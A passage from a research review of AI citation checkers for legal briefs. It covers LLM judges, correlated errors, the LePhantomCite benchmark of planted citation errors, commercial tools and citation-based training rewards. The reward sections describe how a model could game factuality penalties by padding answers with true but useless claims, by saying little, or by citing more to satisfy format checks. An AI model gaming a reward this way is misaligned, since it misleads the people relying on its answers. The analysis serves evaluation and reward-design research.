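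Experts sometimes disagree for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 graders gave similar marks on ten answers. The other five reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute, and the marking rules didn't cover that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave 1 or 2. The models' marks agreed with the majority's. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with a panel of lawyers will therefore also adopt the panel's majority view, which here was that an answer can score well without the decisive statute.

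### Combining several checkers

Only 8 of PARCEL's 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models. Demir and Canbaz therefore suggest that combining models, for example by majority vote, could substantially reduce the risk of error.

Their own figures don't support a majority vote. Four or more models were wrong on 158 claims, so there was no correct majority for 4.65% of the claims, while Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on about 3%. Accepting the most common verdict, even without a majority, would help only where exactly four models were wrong (83 claims) and those four split evenly between the two wrong labels.

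The vote does poorly because the models tend to fail on the same claims. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would lead us to expect four or more models to be wrong on about 4 claims, and all seven to be wrong on about 0.00004. All seven were wrong on 8 claims, which is a sign of shared weaknesses. Some of the overlap may come from wrong labels, since a wrong label counts as an error for every model that gave the right verdict.

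Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven families. Two of the three datasets used the same three verdicts as PARCEL, on everyday sentences instead of court opinions. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. As $k$ grows, the value approaches $1/\bar{\phi}$, about 2.6 here, however many similar judges join the panel.

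The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which court opinions can also contain.

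Using judges from different developers only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, and using different model families or prompts did not remove their shared errors. Retraining the same model helps even less. Two Qwen judges trained with GRPO, which differed only in random seed, had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

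A lawyer who worries more about misses than false alarms could instead flag a claim whenever any model rejects it. On PARCEL, a false claim would then get through only if all seven models accepted it. That happened to at most 8 of the 2,547 false claims, or 0.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash alone let through 3.5%. This rule would also produce more false alarms. Llama rejected about 11% of the supported claims, so the seven models together would flag roughly 11–16% of them, depending on how far their rejections overlapped. Without Llama, the false alarms would drop to roughly 2–5%, and at most 27 false claims, about 1%, would get through.

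## Agents that check a whole passage

The checkers in PARCEL and in Verma's tests each received one citation and the text to compare it with. To check a real brief, someone must first find the citations, match each one to its quotation or statement of law, and fetch the opinions. An agent can do the whole job. It is a language model working in a loop. The model chooses an action such as a search, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again.

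Liu and colleagues built such an agent and ran it with five models on LePhantomCite, their test set of brief excerpts with planted errors. They also ran Claude Code on the same passages for comparison.

### How the agent works

The agent begins by listing every case citation in the passage, with any quotation or holding attached to it. It keeps this list as a written record, labels each item pending, verified as correct, or hallucinated, and updates the record after every action. Liu and colleagues also tried a design called Reflexion, which keeps no such record and lost track of its verdicts as the number of actions grew.

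The agent can look up a reporter citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener by case name, search the web, fetch an opinion, search within that opinion, read part of it, take notes, or think. Its instructions are to try the reporter citation first, then the name, then the web. It checks a quotation by searching the opinion for a short, distinctive phrase, and a holding by reading the opinion in sections.

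The rule for choosing the next action comes from Bayesian optimal experimental design, a statistical method for picking the experiment that should teach the most. The agent should take the action $a$ with the largest expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(\theta \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(\theta \mid h, a, o)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for which citations are false, $h$ is everything the agent has found so far, and $o$ is a result the action might return. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If a citation is as likely to be false as correct, an action that is sure to show which it is gains 1 bit. If the agent is already 99% sure, the same action gains only 0.08 bits, and repeating a look-up that has already failed gains nothing.

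The models are prompted to estimate this quantity in words, and they never calculate it. In practice, the formula therefore amounts to an instruction to search where the most doubt remains.

The agent stops when it submits its answer, which it must do by its 30th step. The answer lists only the items the agent classifies as hallucinated. It omits both verified items and those still marked pending, so the reader can't tell them apart.

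In one published run, on a brief that cites *Mohawk*, the agent confirmed two quoted phrases but not their page numbers, given as 608–09. At step 28, a web search returned a document that appeared to place one phrase on page 608 and the other on page 605. The agent left the page reference pending and so did not flag it, although page 605 is outside the cited range and was a reason to look further.

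### How LePhantomCite was built

Liu and colleagues downloaded 323 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. They excluded briefs with more than 200 citations, split the rest into passages, and sampled 1,000 passages that each cite at least one case. They planted errors in half of these. When they gave a case a false name or number, they changed it throughout the brief so that an agent couldn't spot the error by comparing it with a correct copy nearby.

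The model Qwen3-32B wrote the false quotations and holdings. Its instructions listed seven ways to distort a holding, such as reversing the burden of proof or changing how closely an appeals court reviews a decision. In one example, a question the court "reviewed de novo" (afresh) became one it reviewed only for "abuse of discretion", which defers to the trial judge.

The other 300 items are the model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study that the Princeton team had rechecked by hand. Each is one statement about a case followed by its citation, and only 42 of the 300 are correct.

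The 1,300 items contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 (about a quarter) have an error. Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 390 items and kept the rest as training data for developers.

### What the agents caught

| Model | Recall with search | Precision with search | Recall without search | Precision without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 25.3% |
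| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 31.5% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 35.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 caught more than half of the errors without looking anything up. It may have memorized some of the cases, but some planted errors, such as the made-up reporters, also look wrong without any checking. In one passage, parole officials act "pursuant to the Eighth Amendment's prohibition on cruel and unusual punishment", where the original brief named a District of Columbia statute. A lawyer would find that sentence odd without opening the case.

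Search raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, the loss in precision outweighed the gain in recall, so their F1 scores fell. One reason is that CourtListener's coverage is incomplete, so a model that searches it can wrongly flag a real case as fabricated when the record is missing.

GPT-5 caught more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms. The published percentages imply about 314 errors in the test items. GPT-5 caught about 265 of them and raised roughly 385 false alarms, about one per passage. Claude Code caught about 197 and raised roughly 62 false alarms, about one for every six passages. Claude Code had the higher F1 score (68.8%, compared with 55.0%), although it missed more than twice as many errors. The agents differ in both model and design, so the comparison can't show which made Claude Code more precise.

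The scoring is lenient in that it ignores the agent's reason for flagging something. A flag counts as correct if the flagged text contains the planted error or lies within it. For example, an agent that rejects "830 F.3d at 511" because a look-up failed still gets credit for catching the error, even if the real fault is that the quotation is on page 514.

### Which errors are hardest to catch

The table gives recall for each kind of error. The counts in the second column are inferred from the percentages.

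| Error | Number in the test | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Case-name mismatch | 57 | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Verbatim misquote | 42 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Content misrepresentation | 131 | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| Incorrect pincite | 53 | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 50.9% |

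Five of the six agents had their lowest recall on wrong pages, and the sixth, Qwen3.6-27B, had about the same recall on wrong pages as on content misrepresentation. GPT-5 missed about 25 of the 53 wrong pages but only 22 of the 131 misrepresentations. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that content misrepresentation is the hardest kind of error to detect "across all systems".

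The conclusion could still be right about real briefs, because the test of misrepresentation is probably too easy. In the full dataset, 258 of the 416 misrepresentations appear to come from the 300 model-written holdings. An agent that rejected all 300 without reading any cases would catch those 258 and be right 86% of the time. Results for the holdings that the researchers altered in real briefs would be a better guide, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

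Recall on wrong pages also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the agent. Liu and colleagues report in their blog post that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pages, but the paper gives 52.8%. They attribute the lower figure to missing page numbers in free databases, but this can't explain all of the misses, because about four-fifths of the opinions the agents retrieved had both usable text and page numbers.

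The agent's instructions suggest another cause. They explain how to read page markers and repeat that the agent must report a correct quotation on the wrong page as an error. These instructions would make sense if earlier versions had noticed wrong pages and dismissed them as minor. Claude Code's prompt left out most of this guidance, which may be why Claude Code caught almost none of these errors.

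### Why GPT-5 missed errors, and what the search cost

Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of GPT-5's misses to the agent reaching its step limit before it had checked the citation. They attribute another 30.6% to unreliable behaviour, in which the agent returned its answer in the wrong format, submitted it before checking everything on its list, or failed to list all the quotations and holdings.

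According to the paper, this analysis covers non-existent citations, mismatched names and misquotes, but GPT-5 missed only about two errors of those kinds. The percentages exactly match 18 and 15 of its 49 misses, so they probably cover all five kinds of error. If so, a version of the agent that never ran out of steps could have reached at most 90% recall, and one that also behaved reliably could have reached 95%.

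A higher limit would help less if the agent kept wasting steps. GPT-5 repeated steps in 52.3% of passages, most often by looking up the same citation again after a failed search. By the agent's own rule, such a repeat has an expected gain of zero. In 8.2% of passages, it found a quotation and then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, the agent sometimes began to treat a quotation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

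Claude Code repeated only 7.4% of its calls, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed how the tools worked instead of looking up which ones were available.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per passage, about twice as many as Qwen3-8B. The extra steps were partly useful, because 37.3% of GPT-5's actions were searches inside opinions, where it could check quotations and holdings. Only 14.9% of Qwen3-8B's actions were searches of this kind, and nearly half were citation look-ups.

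The dataset averages about 3.5 citations per item, so GPT-5 needed roughly 4.4 steps per citation. Each step takes two calls to the model, one to choose the action and one to update the record. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take about 440 steps and 880 calls. Repeated citations to the same case would reduce these totals, but they could also be higher, since GPT-5 hit the limit before finishing on 29.5% of passages. Liu and colleagues expect both the waste and the unreliable behaviour to get worse in long briefs, which they did not test.

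### Real mistakes in old briefs

The 17 human errors that GPT-5 found in the original briefs come from 13 documents, and most are typos. One brief cites "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, another gives volume 624 of a reporter instead of 642, and a third cites page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for a passage on page 68.

These finds show that an agent can catch errors nobody planted, including some missed by the lawyers who signed the briefs. But most of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were in fact false alarms.

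Correcting the labels also gave GPT-5 a small advantage. Liu and colleagues reviewed only GPT-5's flags, so if another model found a real mistake that GPT-5 missed, that still counts as a false alarm.

### When false citations are rare

LePhantomCite has far more errors than an ordinary brief, and precision falls as errors become rarer. If a share $q$ of citations is false, and a checker has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of the correct citations, then

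$$\text{precision} = \frac{rq}{rq + f(1-q)}$$

A hypothetical checker has 85% recall and wrongly flags 5% of correct citations. If 2% of 1,000 citations were false, it would catch 17 of the 20 false ones and miss 3. It would also flag 49 of the 980 correct ones, so 17 of its 66 flags, about one in four, would be right. If a quarter of the citations were false, as in LePhantomCite, 85% of its flags would be right.

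The same calculation can be done with measured rates. Verma directly reports false alarm rates of 4.1% to 52.0% with the standard prompt, which the table below uses. The Princeton agents' rates have to be estimated. The test items contain about 1,040 correct citations, so GPT-5 raises about 37 false alarms per 100 correct citations, and Claude Code about 6. These estimates may be somewhat high, because an agent can flag one citation several times.

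| Checker | Caught (of 20) | Missed | False alarms (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 17 | 3 | 49 | 26% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, LePhantomCite | 13 | 7 | 59 | 18% |
| GPT-5 agent, LePhantomCite | 17 | 3 | 364 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong pages in briefs | 11 | 9 | 53 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong pages in briefs | 17 | 3 | 117 | 12% |
| GPT-4o, wrong pages in briefs | 16 | 4 | 498 | 3% |

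The last three rows use Verma's results and assume that every false citation has a wrong page. No checker in the table matches both the illustrative checker's recall and its low rate of false alarms. GPT-5 matches its recall but raises about seven times as many false alarms, while Claude Code comes close on false alarms but misses more than twice as many false citations.

A checker may still be useful to a lawyer if only one in four of its flags is correct. With the illustrative checker, someone would read 66 cases instead of 1,000 and find 17 of the 20 errors. About 0.3% of the citations it passed would be false, down from 2% of all the citations. GPT-5's flags, about 380 of them, would save much less work, and a reader who finds that 24 flags in 25 are wrong may stop checking them carefully.

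At this error rate, a checker with 85% recall could flag no more than 1.7% of the correct citations if at least half of its flags were to be right. None of the 14 model configurations in Verma's study had a false alarm rate close to that low. However, one result suggests that recall can rise without more false alarms. When Verma set GPT-5.4 to reason at length, its recall on wrong pages in briefs rose from 64.0% to 82.0%, while its false alarm rate stayed at about 14%.

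### Commercial checkers

Lawyers can already buy tools that do some of this work. *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black's 2026 column for the ABA Journal, describes seven, from free websites to add-ins for Microsoft Word. One, CiteSentinel, starts at $19.99 per document and checks only whether the cited cases are valid. Black advises buyers to ask how accurate a tool is and which databases it searches, but gives no error rates for any of the seven.

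The companies' own accounts mostly describe how their products work. BriefCatch's checker, RealityCheck, has two layers, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). The first checks names, courts and volume numbers against legal databases without AI. The second uses a model to judge whether a quotation appears in the cited opinion and whether the opinion supports the claim. The tool then marks each citation green, yellow or red.

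BriefCatch, which sells the tool, demonstrated it on a filing from *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, in which a federal appeals court had already identified false quotations and misstated holdings. That demonstration can't show how many errors the tool would miss in other filings.

Clearbrief's chief executive, Jacqueline Schafer, says the company's Cite Check Report gives law firm partners "documented proof that they satisfied their ethical obligations", according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). A record that someone ran a check is useful, but it doesn't prove that the check was accurate.

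*LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (LawSites, 2025) describes the closest thing to an outside trial of a checker, a journalist's test of LawDroid's CiteCheck AI. He uploaded the filing from *Mata*, and in about 50 seconds the tool marked all the fabricated cases as invalid. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one filing, and its fake cases are the most famous in the field.

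The tool had marked some of those cases invalid because it could not find them. If it does this for every citation without a match in CourtListener, it would wrongly reject about 100 of every 1,000 real citations in briefs like the Princeton team's.

LawDroid's chief executive, Tom Martin, promoted the product by claiming that, according to Stanford research, AI tools "may generate fabricated citations up to 88% of the time". The number matches Dahl and colleagues' result for Llama 2, but that result is the rate of wrong answers to questions about real cases, not the rate of fabricated citations.

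Independent researchers have tested related products. Magesh and colleagues graded research tools, which write answers instead of checking someone else's. Vals AI did the same in a 2025 study. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to that study and that vLex withdrew before publication, so it omits the three largest legal research platforms.

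Three commercial citators did poorly in an independent test of how they recorded negative treatment of one case by another. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), an article about a competing product, reports the test, which a researcher named Hellyer carried out. He counted a failure when a citator left out the treatment, labelled it positive or neutral, or described it wrongly. Shepard's failed 33% of the time, KeyCite 38% and BCite 72%. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 15% of the sample. A checker that relies on a citator to catch overruled authority will repeat the citator's mistakes, but the study did not test how well software spots fabricated cases.

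No independent study appears to have measured both the misses and the false alarms of a commercial citation checker. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to audit such tools before buying them. Because the dataset is public, a company could tune its product to the passages in it, so an auditor would also need briefs with errors that the company had never seen.

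## Using a citation check as a training reward

A developer can also run a citation check during training and reward the answers that pass. Several research groups have done this for law, mostly with small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the published rewards depend only on whether a citation is well formed or was in the prompt, while others depend on whether the cited law exists or on a judge model's rating of the reasoning.

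### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of these groups use GRPO, which compares a model's answers with one another. For each prompt $q$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $s_r$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

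Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It does so by maximising

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clipping limits how far one update can move that ratio, and the last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference version. The checker's verdicts enter the formula only through $A_i$.

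Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose GRPO for the Chinese legal model described in *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report*, partly because a critic is usually as large as the model being trained.

*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot et al., 2025) trains models with a reward that checks their citations. The models receive a question and about ten sections of Thai legislation retrieved by a search system, and must list the sections that support the answer. Correct formatting earns up to 1 point. A correctly formatted answer earns another 0.5 points if it cites nothing outside the supplied sections. An answer that passes both checks earns up to 1 more point for citation F1, which compares the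 cited sections with the correct ones in the dataset.

Suppose the search system supplies sections A, B and C, and the correct citations are A and B. If the first two checks are all-or-nothing, four possible answers score as follows:

| Sections cited | Format | Nothing outside the prompt | Citation F1 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | +0.87 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.30 | +0.53 |
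| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 | +0.30 |
| A and D | 1 | 0 | Not scored | 1.00 | −1.70 |

The mean reward is 1.99 and the standard deviation is 0.58. Even the answer that omits B has a positive advantage, because the answer that cites D pulls the average down. Once the model stops citing sections from outside the prompt, an answer that omits B gets a negative advantage. In a group with only the first three answers, the advantages would be +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14.

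Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. The three rewards in that second group lie within 0.33 of each other, yet their advantages are almost as far apart as those in the full group. But if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all cite outside sections and score 1.0.

The second check tests whether a section was in the prompt, not whether it is real or correct. Section D might be a real provision that governs the question but that the search system missed. Citing it would earn 1.0, the same as citing an invented section and less than the 2.17 for citing A alone. The check would also accept a repealed section if the search system had supplied it. Because none of the three parts checks the text of the answer, a model could misstate both A and B and still earn 2.5.

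### Results on Thai law

In their main experiments, Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore added a reward for the answer itself. One version measured how similar the answer was to a reference answer by converting both into vectors and comparing them. The other used a larger language model to assess how fully the answer covered the reference and whether the two contradicted each other.

They trained three models built on the same 7-billion-parameter design. Qwen2.5 is a general model, while Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5 had extra pretraining on Thai text. The training questions concerned corporate and commercial law, and a separate test on tax rulings measured how well the training carried over to another field. The table gives citation F1 before training, after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers) and after GRPO:

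| Model and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO with judge | GRPO with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, commercial law | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Typhoon2, commercial law | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, commercial law | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, tax law | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Typhoon2, tax law | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, tax law | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

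On commercial law, GRPO raised citation F1 by 63–90% and beat supervised fine-tuning every time. On tax law, it lowered Qwen2.5's score by 20–26% but raised the scores of the two Thai-trained models by 13–66%. The smallest of these gains, from 0.185 to 0.209, is within the variation between repeated runs of the test. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 0.71 on commercial law and 0.44 on tax law.

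Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest that GRPO mostly increases how often a model gives good answers it could already find, which would explain why the models that knew more Thai benefited on unfamiliar law. The search system also limited the tax results. They report that the sections it retrieved allowed a citation F1 of at most 0.48 for tax law, compared with 0.92 for commercial law.

Better citations did not always come with better answers. The similarity reward gave OpenThaiGPT1.5 its best citation score on tax law, but its answers covered less of the reference answer than before training (0.25, down from 0.34). Similarity to the reference roughly tracked answer quality on commercial law but had almost no relation to it on tax law. The similarity reward's advantage was its cost, about $85 of computing per training run compared with $216 for the judge.

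The team also trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 on the citation reward alone. Its citation F1 on commercial law rose by 56%, less than with either answer reward, and its answers became slightly worse than before training. On tax law, its citation F1 fell by 10%. The researchers conclude that a model cites best when it is also rewarded for good answers. That is plausible, but the drop on tax law is again smaller than the variation between test runs. They also appear to have trained each version only once. The variation they report comes from asking the same trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much repeating the training would change the results.

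### What other legal rewards verify

The LexPro reward checks less than the Thai one. It covers the format of a document and the presence of intermediate reasoning steps, but it doesn't look up statutes or cases. Rewarding the form of citations can simply produce more of them. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model wrote about ten times as many citations after this kind of training.

Checking that a statute is genuine is a stricter test. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this one of six auxiliary rewards for a model trained mainly on Chinese law. The main reward, for the quality of the final answer, stays on throughout training. The auxiliary rewards are used one at a time, and each one ends when the model's best score on a separate set of questions stops improving. The program then restores the best version of the model from that period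 before starting the next reward. This limits how long a model can exploit a faulty check, provided that the damage shows up in its score on the separate questions.

Most of the gain in statute use came from supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. On a test of applying the right statutory provisions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 0.315 to 0.667 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 0.689 after reinforcement learning. All the rewards together therefore added 0.022, and the authenticity check accounts for only part of that. A model trained from Llama 3.1 improved similarly, from 0.099 to 0.414 and then to 0.437.

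Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, used a language model as the judge instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law, with the reward

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

The accuracy and format scores are each 0 or 1. The judge scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2 based on how well the model's reasoning agrees with the standard answer, and its instructions also mention proper citation form. The judge compares texts without looking anything up, so it could approve an invented article number in otherwise sensible reasoning.

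Legal validity contributes at most 0.2 of a possible 1.2 to the reward, but with GRPO its influence depends on the group of answers being compared. If all the answers to a question are correct and well formatted, the accuracy and format rewards cancel out, and the judge's score alone determines the advantages. The judge therefore matters most on questions that the model already gets right. Cai and colleagues' benchmark consists of 800 multiple-choice questions, so a high score doesn't show whether the model cites real law.

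A reward can also rely on what a human author cited. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the source for a passage in an academic paper. The model can choose only from papers it has retrieved from a scholarly index, which rules out invented ones. It succeeds if it picks the paper the original author cited. A legal version could learn from published opinions in the same way. But lawyers can often support a point with several cases, and this reward would count all but one as wrong.

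### Preference training and formal proof

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a checker during training. A developer prepares pairs of texts in advance, one good and one bad, and trains the model to raise the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. Ovcharov trained his small language model this way, on pairs he made with a program that corrupted real citations from his graph. Because the pairs are fixed, the model can't learn to exploit weaknesses in a live checker. But the training corrects only the errors the program planted, not the mistakes the model makes itself.

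Even on harder pairs, high accuracy would show only that the model picks the correct text when shown both versions. It could still invent citations when writing freely.

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a reward based on formal proof. A language model would translate a statute into a computer program, and separate software, which they call the kernel, would check the program by fixed logical rules. A well-formed program would earn full marks if it passes a set of tests taken from legal commentary and worked examples, and partial credit if it fails them. A program that is not well formed would earn nothing.

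The paper's simplest example is calculating deadlines under German law. A period triggered by an event starts the next day, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. The kernel could prove that no input produces a deadline earlier than the event. For questions that require judgment, such as whether an activity is "economic in nature", it could confirm only that the argument addresses each required step in the right order.

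Heydari and Leowald haven't compared their system with any other, and they describe the article as a theoretical foundation. They argue that a model couldn't game the reward, because the kernel never rewards what it can't certify. But they admit that a program may encode the wrong rule. For example, a program that counts from the wrong day still earns the full reward if none of the tests covers that situation. They also leave to future work the extension that would check whether a cited case exists and whether a summary of its ruling is faithful. For now, the proposal is more useful for tax rules and deadlines than for checking the citations in a brief.

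### Penalising false claims in medicine

Researchers were rewarding models for the quality of their text before they turned to legal citations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe early translation and summarisation systems that earned rewards for resembling a reference text, which does not guarantee that the output is true. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which measures factual accuracy by splitting a long answer into single claims and checking each against Wikipedia. Later work, such as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), turned measurements of this kind into training rewards.

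Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, give a detailed account of such a reward for a medical model. One language model splits each answer into claims. A second searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. In the simplest version, the total reward is the score for a helpful answer minus a penalty proportional to the share of false claims:

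$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{false}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

A model can exploit this formula in two ways. It can pad the answer with true but useless statements, which Dou and colleagues call dilution. If 2 of 20 claims are false, adding 20 such statements halves the false share from 10% to 5% without correcting anything. The model can also say as little as possible. In a legal brief, it could add citations to famous cases as padding or cite almost nothing.

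To prevent dilution, they group claims that mean the same thing and keep one from each group, so repeating a true statement gains nothing. Each remaining claim $c$ then gets a weight $w(c)$, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, and the penalty becomes

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathbb{I}(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

where $\mathbb{I}(c)$ is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one. The weights are meant to make errors in the core of the diagnosis cost more than errors in passing remarks. As written, though, the formula gives a high weight to any claim that takes up a whole sentence, however trivial it is. Twenty different truisms in twenty sentences would still dilute the penalty.

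To prevent conservatism, they apply the penalty in full only to answers that are already good:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An answer with a task score of 0.75 receives less than 1% of the penalty, one at 0.85 receives half, and one at 0.95 receives over 99%. The model can therefore learn to give useful answers before false claims start to reduce its reward much.

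This gate can also give a better answer a lower reward. If 20% of an answer's claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain, a task score of 0.80 gives a total reward of 0.785, but a task score of 0.95 gives only 0.751 because the penalty now applies almost in full. This reversal can happen only when the share of such claims exceeds 8%. That was about the highest rate in the published training curves, so the reversal may have had little effect on Baichuan-M3. Legal answers could easily exceed 8%, since the models in Fan and colleagues' test got at least a quarter of their legal claims wrong.

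The reward worked well by the developers' own measurements. The finished model made about half as many refuted claims as a version trained without the reward (2.45% versus 4.68%) and fewer uncertain ones (2.07% versus 3.64%). Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, the simple penalty reduced false claims by about as much but severely damaged the model's medical reasoning. With no penalty, false claims became more common as training went on.

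However, Dou and colleagues counted the false claims with a more careful version of the same system that supplied the reward. If that system tends to accept a certain kind of error, the model may have learned to make that error without it showing up in the count. The training version's claim extractor also found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers, so false statements among the rest could go unpenalized. To save time, the system reused earlier verdicts for similar claims, so it could treat two different drug doses as the same. In law, it could confuse two page numbers or two defendants with similar names.

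The medical reward also treats an uncertain claim as badly as a refuted one. A citation reward that did the same would penalize the model for real citations that the database could not match. CourtListener could not match roughly 10% of real citations.

Dou and colleagues also compared the model's false claims with what it appeared to believe internally. After training, 44.9% of the false claims matched those beliefs, a higher share than before. They conclude that the reward taught the model few new facts and mainly brought its statements closer to what it already knew. If that also holds for legal citations, such training could teach a model to leave out citations it doubts, but the model would still need a database to find the right ones.

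### Scoring "I don't know"

A model will leave out doubtful citations only if doing so can score higher than guessing. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the required confidence. This reverses the earlier calculation of when a citation is worth including, because the developer chooses the threshold and derives the penalty from it. A threshold of 90%, for example, requires a penalty of 9 points.

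Kalai and colleagues intended the rule mainly for tests, but a developer can use the same scores as a reward. When a model drafts a brief, saying "I don't know" would mean leaving out the citation or telling the lawyer that it found no authority.

A developer could instead give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each of these rewards and dividing by $1-t$ gives Kalai and colleagues' scores. The two schemes would have the same effect under standard GRPO, because its advantages don't change when someone adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The effect depends on how large the reward for abstaining is relative to the other two.

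Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when the reward for saying "I don't know" is too high. One of their experiments used grade-school maths problems and a small Qwen2.5 model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. "I don't know" always earned $b$, a correct answer earned $r$, and a wrong one earned nothing, so answering earned about $0.7r$ on average. They predicted that the model would keep answering if $0.7r$ was more than $b$ and would otherwise drift towards always saying "I don't know".

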